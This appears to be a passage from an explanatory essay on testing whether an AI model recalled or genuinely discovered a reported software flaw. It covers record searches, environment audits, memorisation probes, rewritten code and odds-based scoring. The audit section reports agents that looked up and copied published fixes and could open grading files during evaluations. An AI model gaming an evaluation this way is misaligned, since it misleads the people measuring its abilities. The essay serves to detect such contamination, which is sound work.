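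A real rediscovery may have happened a week earlier. According to a timeline from the security site Reconix, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws nine hours after Kim. The timeline also shows that Kim's first patch for that flaw appeared on a public mailing list the same day, so Chen could have seen it, although nothing suggests that he did. Copy Fail could also have led both men to the same part of the kernel, where Theori said its own scan had found more flaws.

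### How often people found the same flaws before AI

People were finding each other's flaws long before they had language models, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since discovered and made public. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile in a year.

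For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead gathered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted those that more than one party had reported. They concluded that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days.

The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND's method misses a second finder who also keeps the flaw secret, and a group that collects exploits has reason to prefer flaws that other people are unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products, most of them with programmes that pay for reports, where many people look for flaws in the same places.

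Bagnall's figure of a third is higher than either of these, but it was his impression of one project, with no time limit and no earlier rate for comparison. Even a real increase could come from having more searchers rather than from models with the same memories. Suppose each searcher has an independent 5% chance of finding any given flaw. With two searchers, about 3% of the flaws found will have more than one finder. With 20 searchers, the share is about 41%. Language models have made searching much cheaper, so duplicates would become more common even if every finder worked each flaw out from the code.

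## How to check whether a reported flaw was recalled or discovered

Suppose a company announces that its model has found the missing length check in Larder, the invented file server, and that nobody had reported it before. To test the claim, an outsider first searches for earlier records that could have revealed the flaw, then checks which of them the model could have had access to, and finally runs experiments on the model. The searches come first because they take little effort and because most of the experiments need a particular record to test for.

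Korda and Evron argue that finding unknown flaws in live software is direct evidence of skill, because nobody wrote the code as a test and it may not be in the training data. The FreeBSD case shows why this evidence is not sufficient on its own.

Before the test starts, the company needs to tell the tester the exact versions of the program and the model, the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the run and the full prompt. A hash commitment can help confirm the date, but not where the answer came from.

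### Search the program's own record

The tester looks for the flaw in the CVE list, the project's advisories, its bug tracker, its mailing lists and its history of code changes. A search for "Larder buffer overflow" can miss a report from someone who saw a crash but didn't know the cause. The names of the faulty function and file make better search terms. Tracing the faulty line through the project's history also helps, because it shows whether any later version or side branch changed it.

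If there is an earlier record of the same flaw, the flaw was not new to the world. If that record is older than the model's training cutoff, the model may have recalled it. Finding no record suggests that the flaw was new but doesn't prove it, partly because developers often fix errors without describing them as security flaws.

This seems to have happened with libheif, a library that many programs use to open photos in the HEIC format. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron was looking for a way into Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's help forum, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the copy of libheif that came with Discourse. The model found that this copy lacked some security fixes, which left it open to a memory overflow. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before but didn't document the change as a security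 fix, and the flaw received no CVE number. Hacktron suggests this may be why Debian, the version of Linux that supplied the copy, hadn't yet added the fix to its older package.

If that is right, a search of the CVE list would have missed the flaw, even though the changed code had been public since 2025. Opus 4.8's cutoff is probably around the start of 2026, so its training data may well include that code.

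Hacktron's *Security Advisories*, a list on the company's website, connects the Discourse problem to CVE-2026-32882 and credits Hikai with the original discovery. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026), which checked Hacktron's account against the advisories, also treats this as the flaw. The CVE record appeared on 19 May, two months before Hacktron's search. But NVD's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) describes an error that allows reading beyond reserved memory, while Hacktron describes one that also allowed writing. These may be two flaws in the same library, or the record may understate a single one. Debian's update of 8 August doesn't settle which, because it repaired twelve libheif flaws together. In either case, developers had repaired the flaw before the model reported it.

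A tester can catch unlabelled fixes by comparing the code of two versions instead of relying on descriptions of the changes. If Larder's newest version checks the length and the tested version doesn't, someone added the check, even if the note on the change doesn't mention it. Sometimes a programmer removes an error by accident while rewriting a function for speed. The new code then contains the fix, but nothing marks the old code as dangerous, so a model would learn much less about the flaw from the change.

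Outsiders can't search private bug reports, so the tester has to ask the maintainers to search them. Mozilla's engineers did this search for the Firefox findings.

### Search related programs

The same flaw may be on record under another program's name. The tester reads copyright notices and the notes on early code changes to learn where the code came from, then searches other projects for its unusual features, such as function names or buffer sizes. For FreeBSD, "rpchdr", the name of a 128-byte buffer, would have been a good search term because the Kerberos function has a buffer of the same name and size. For Larder, the search should lead to Pantry and its 2018 fix.

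If a related program has a fix, the tester can compare the two functions line by line and judge how much work the earlier record would have saved. A search for such fixes easily misses code that someone has renamed or translated into another programming language.

Flaws can also be related without shared ancestry. In 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai used AI to help find a serious flaw in Ghostscript, a program that displays and prints documents. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* (2026) describes it as a variant of a recurring type of Ghostscript flaw. The company behind Ghostscript had fixed a related flaw in the same font-handling file in 2018. Any person or model that knew about that fix would have had a good reason to read the file again. The 2018 record reveals which file to look in and the general idea of the flaw, but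 evidently not the new flaw itself, which remained for another eight years.

A tester could continue this search indefinitely, because almost every flaw resembles some other flaw. A useful report therefore lists the projects the tester searched, the search terms they used, and the closest match they found. Without that list, readers have little basis for judging a claim that the tester found no similar flaw.

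### Audit what the agent could reach

The tester next lists everything the agent could read during the run: files, project history, installed packages, test inputs and websites. Searching the whole environment for a distinctive line from the fix can reveal copies in folders nobody thought to check.

For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) assembled 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects and had agents try to repair them. In several cases, an agent with web access searched for the bug's issue number and copied the published fix word for word. They also warn that the way testers copy a project affects how much of its later history comes with it, possibly including the fix. Grading files can also leak the answer if the agent has permission to open them. Le and colleagues reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and data sets and found at least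 one of these weaknesses, or another design flaw, in most of them.

CAISI likewise found agents looking up published solutions during its evaluations.

An audit of this kind can show that the agent opened a page or file containing the answer, which is about the clearest evidence of copying a tester can get. It can also rule out outside sources if the environment was offline and clean. It can't show what the model had stored in its weights.

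The audit can also fail if the logs are incomplete or the agent can download packages. Testers often allow downloads so that the agent can build the program, but the agent may then download a newer version that contains the fix. Blocking all downloads is also a problem because, as Le and colleagues point out, an agent that isn't allowed to install what a project needs may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. A sensible compromise is to install the necessary packages beforehand, in versions older than the fix, and then disconnect the network.

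### Ask for the flaw without showing the code

A model with no access to outside information about a flaw may still remember it. The simplest test is to switch off the model's tools and ask what security flaws Larder 4.1 contains. If its answer names the function, the 256-byte limit and the missing check, the model remembers the flaw.

An answer like "Probably a buffer overflow" doesn't show that the model remembers the flaw, because it is a good guess for any old file server. The tester should ask many times and include invented programs, to see how often the model makes up a plausible flaw. As with a question about the Kerberos flaw, a wrong answer doesn't rule out recall, and a right one shows only that the model could have recalled the flaw.

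In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) apply a more formal version of this test to bug-fixing benchmarks. They take code from a project, cut it off just before a particular word and ask the model to continue. They choose code that appears several times in the project, because models memorise repeated text more easily. The missing word is one that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. They count a hit if any of the model's answers contains the exact word.

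A model that has never seen the project will still get some hits by luck. If the chance of a lucky hit is P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n attempts is

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With 6 hits in 20 attempts (invented figures) and P₀ = 0.1, p is about 1%, so the model has probably seen the project. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project.

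For projects that seem to be in the training data, Wu and colleagues then check whether the fix was still in the public code at the model's cutoff. They tested the method on three open models whose training data is known. It scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean bugs.

Wu and colleagues next applied the method to two bug-repair tests, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. When they removed the bugs it flagged, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than a fifth on medium-difficulty tasks. They also report that this kind of loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they take as a sign that newer models rely less on memory.

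Some of the loss may instead come from difficulty. The remaining bugs include those whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, and these could be hard for any model. Testing a model with an earlier training cutoff on the same bugs would help separate the two explanations, as it does in date-split tests.

Wu and colleagues chose this indirect method because comparing a model's patch with the developers' patch is unreliable. A model can work out the same fix from the bug description, and a model that has memorised the idea of a fix can write it differently. Comparing reports of flaws is unreliable too, because two people who both notice Larder's missing check will describe it in much the same words.

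### Run the model on a patched copy

The tester gives the model a version of the program without the flaw, using the same prompt and number of attempts. A model that reads the code should stop reporting the flaw. If it still reports the flaw, it may be repeating a remembered account or guessing that the code is faulty, as most of the models in AISLE's FreeBSD test seemed to do. To tell these apart, the tester can also give the model correct functions with no history of flaws. If it reports flaws in those too, it is probably guessing.

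A repeated report can still be correct, because the patch may not work. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47251*, the fix for an earlier flaw in libheif contained an arithmetic error in the check it added, so a specially made file could still trigger the same faulty read. The tester therefore has to read the repeated report. The model has examined the patched code if the report explains why the new check fails, but not if the report describes the check as missing.

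The tester must also make sure that only the patched copy has the fix. The version number may not show this because, as iTnews notes, Linux distributors often add a fix but keep the old number. Running a proof of concept on both copies shows whether each is vulnerable.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's answers. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested about ten models, all now old, on vulnerable code and its patched counterparts. A prompt that asked the models to recheck their reasoning cut the share of unclear answers from 20.3% to 9.1%. If the tester uses different prompts for the vulnerable and patched versions, a difference in the answers may come from the prompts rather than the code.

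A model can pass this test from memory if it has seen both the faulty function and its official fix. The tester can prevent that by writing a new fix that looks nothing like the official one. For a newly reported flaw, the tester may have to write a fix anyway, since no official one exists yet.

### Rewrite the code but keep the flaw

This test changes or removes everything recognisable in the code but keeps the flaw. For Larder, the tester could rename the project, files, functions and variables, remove the comments, reduce the 256-byte buffer to 192 bytes and move the copying into a separate function. A proof of concept should still crash the rewritten program, and ordinary requests should work.

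Rewriting can make any program harder to follow, so the tester also rewrites programs with other flaws for comparison, as in the test suggested for FreeBSD. These flaws should be about as difficult but have no public record. If success falls by 40 percentage points on Larder and by 10 on the others (these figures are also invented), recall is the obvious explanation for the extra drop of about 30 points.

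Memory can greatly affect the results of such tests. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked tasks as on others, although the leaked tasks may also have been easier. They also cite a study that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in common vulnerability data sets were wrong, so a tester who takes comparison flaws from such a set has to check them by hand.

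The new names need to be ordinary, because replacing "name_length" with "x7" removes information that any genuine analysis would use and may let the model infer that someone has disguised the code. A strong model may also recognize lightly rewritten code and recall the flaw, so equal success on the original and rewritten versions is better evidence of analysis when the rewriting is thorough.

### Remove hints one at a time

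Many claims come from runs in which the model received help, such as the type of flaw, the file name or a CVE number. The tester repeats the run without one of these, then without another, and records how much worse the model does each time.

The CVE number is the most useful hint to remove, because it contains no information about the code. A model that works from the code should do equally well without it. If success drops, the model was probably using the number to recall the flaw or look it up on the web. Removing the program's name is a similar test, though a model may also use the name to draw on general knowledge of how that program works.

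Removing a technical description is a weaker test. As in the first GPT-4 study, a model will do worse without the description whether it remembers the flaw or has to search for it.

Help unrelated to the flaw can also change the result. Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 instructions for building and testing each project. In C and C++ projects, the share of bugs where the agent's repair stopped the crash rose by about 20%. The gain was much smaller in Go and Rust, whose projects follow more uniform conventions. A tester who removes the build instructions along with the CVE number could easily mistake the resulting drop for a sign that the model had relied on recall.

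### Combine the results as odds

None of these tests is decisive, but a tester can combine them with the rule behind the earlier estimates for FreeBSD and OpenBSD:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | recall) / P(result | derivation)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the model recalled the answer rather than deriving it from the code. P(result | recall) is the chance of the test result if the model recalled the answer, and P(result | derivation) is the chance if it derived the answer. Suppose these are the chances of finding Larder's flaw in a single run. All figures are invented.

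| Version of the code | If the model relies on recall | If the model derives the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% |
| Rewritten | 20% | 60% |

The model found the flaw in the original code, which multiplies the odds of recall by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. The tester then runs it ten times on the rewritten code, and it succeeds three times. The three successes and seven failures multiply the odds by

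(0.2 / 0.6)³ × (0.8 / 0.4)⁷ ≈ 4.7

The two results together multiply the odds of recall by about 6.1, but the search for earlier records can matter as much as the experiments because it affects the starting odds. If the tester had found Pantry's fix and thought recall and derivation equally likely before the experiments, the results would raise the chance of recall from 50% to about 86%. If a thorough search had found no earlier record, the tester might have started from odds of 1 to 20, and the same results would raise the chance of recall only to about 23%.

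The answer also depends heavily on the rates. Suppose a model working from the code would find the rewritten flaw in 40% of runs instead of 60%. The ten runs then multiply the odds by about 0.9, which is hardly any evidence. The tester can estimate this rate from the comparison flaws. The rate for recall is harder to estimate, because it requires flaws the model is known to have memorised. The tester could get such flaws by training an open model on some advisories, though that model may behave differently from the one under test.

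A finding can combine recall and discovery, because a model may remember that a function has caused trouble and then work out the rest. I'd therefore treat the final figure as a rough guide and report the assumptions beside it.

### Read the transcript, but don't rely on the model's explanation

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did with its tools. It can show that the agent opened a page with the answer, or that it tested several wrong ideas before it reached the right one, as Big Sleep did with SQLite. It is weaker evidence of what the model recalled, because a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it, as in the FreeBSD case.

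Asking the model afterwards whether it remembered the flaw adds little evidence, because the model may have no reliable way to tell where an idea came from. In the study by Hu and colleagues, most of the outside knowledge that Claude Sonnet 5 cited was wrong, so even when a model says it recalled the flaw, that claim needs checking against a real record.

### Use statistical tests only to raise suspicion

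Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on than to other text, and several tests for contamination use this difference. These tests require the model's probabilities, which the developers of many leading models don't release.

Detection methods also work badly on models that have had further training. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two small models were deliberately trained on half of the questions from six mathematics and science tests, together with worked answers. Ten detection methods were then tested on them. On one of the models, the method given the most information scored 89% at distinguishing seen questions from unseen ones, where guessing would score 50%. Several simpler methods scored around 73%.

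The researchers then gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces what led to right answers. Detection generally got worse as this training went on, even when the practice problems were clean. Having seen the test questions still helped the models. After clean practice, one contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a version that had never seen the questions. When the researchers instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last stage of training, most detectors did little better than chance.

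These were small models answering exam questions, so the exact figures won't carry over to flaws in code. But developers routinely use reinforcement learning on the models that now find flaws, so a negative result from such a detector is poor evidence that a model hasn't seen an advisory, though a positive result still deserves attention. BenchChecker doesn't need the probabilities, but Wu and colleagues tested it on three older coding models, and it could be less accurate on recent ones.

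### Match the test to the route

Each test covers some of the four routes by which a known answer can reach a model and leaves others open.

| Test | Training data | Prompt | Files within reach | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the program's record | Finds answers published before the cutoff | Shows whether a hint came from a known record | Identifies fixes to look for | Finds pages the agent could have opened |
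| Search of related programs | Finds fixes to similar code | Shows whether a hint came from a related fix | Identifies related code to look for | Finds pages about related flaws |
| Environment audit | Not covered | Covered if the full prompt survives | Covered | Covered if the logs are complete |
| Question without code | Detects a stored record; a wrong answer proves little | Closed, if the question contains no hints | Closed | Closed, with tools off |
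| Patched copy | A repeated report suggests recall or guessing | A leading prompt can cause the same result | A copied answer can cause the same result | A copied answer can cause the same result |
| Rewritten code | A larger drop than on comparison flaws suggests recall | Hints must fit the new names | Makes matching files harder to recognise | Makes the flaw harder to look up |
| Hint removal | A drop without the CVE number suggests recall or lookup | Measures what each hint contributes | Not covered | A drop without the CVE number may also mean lookup |
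| Statistical detector | A positive result suggests exposure; later training can hide it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
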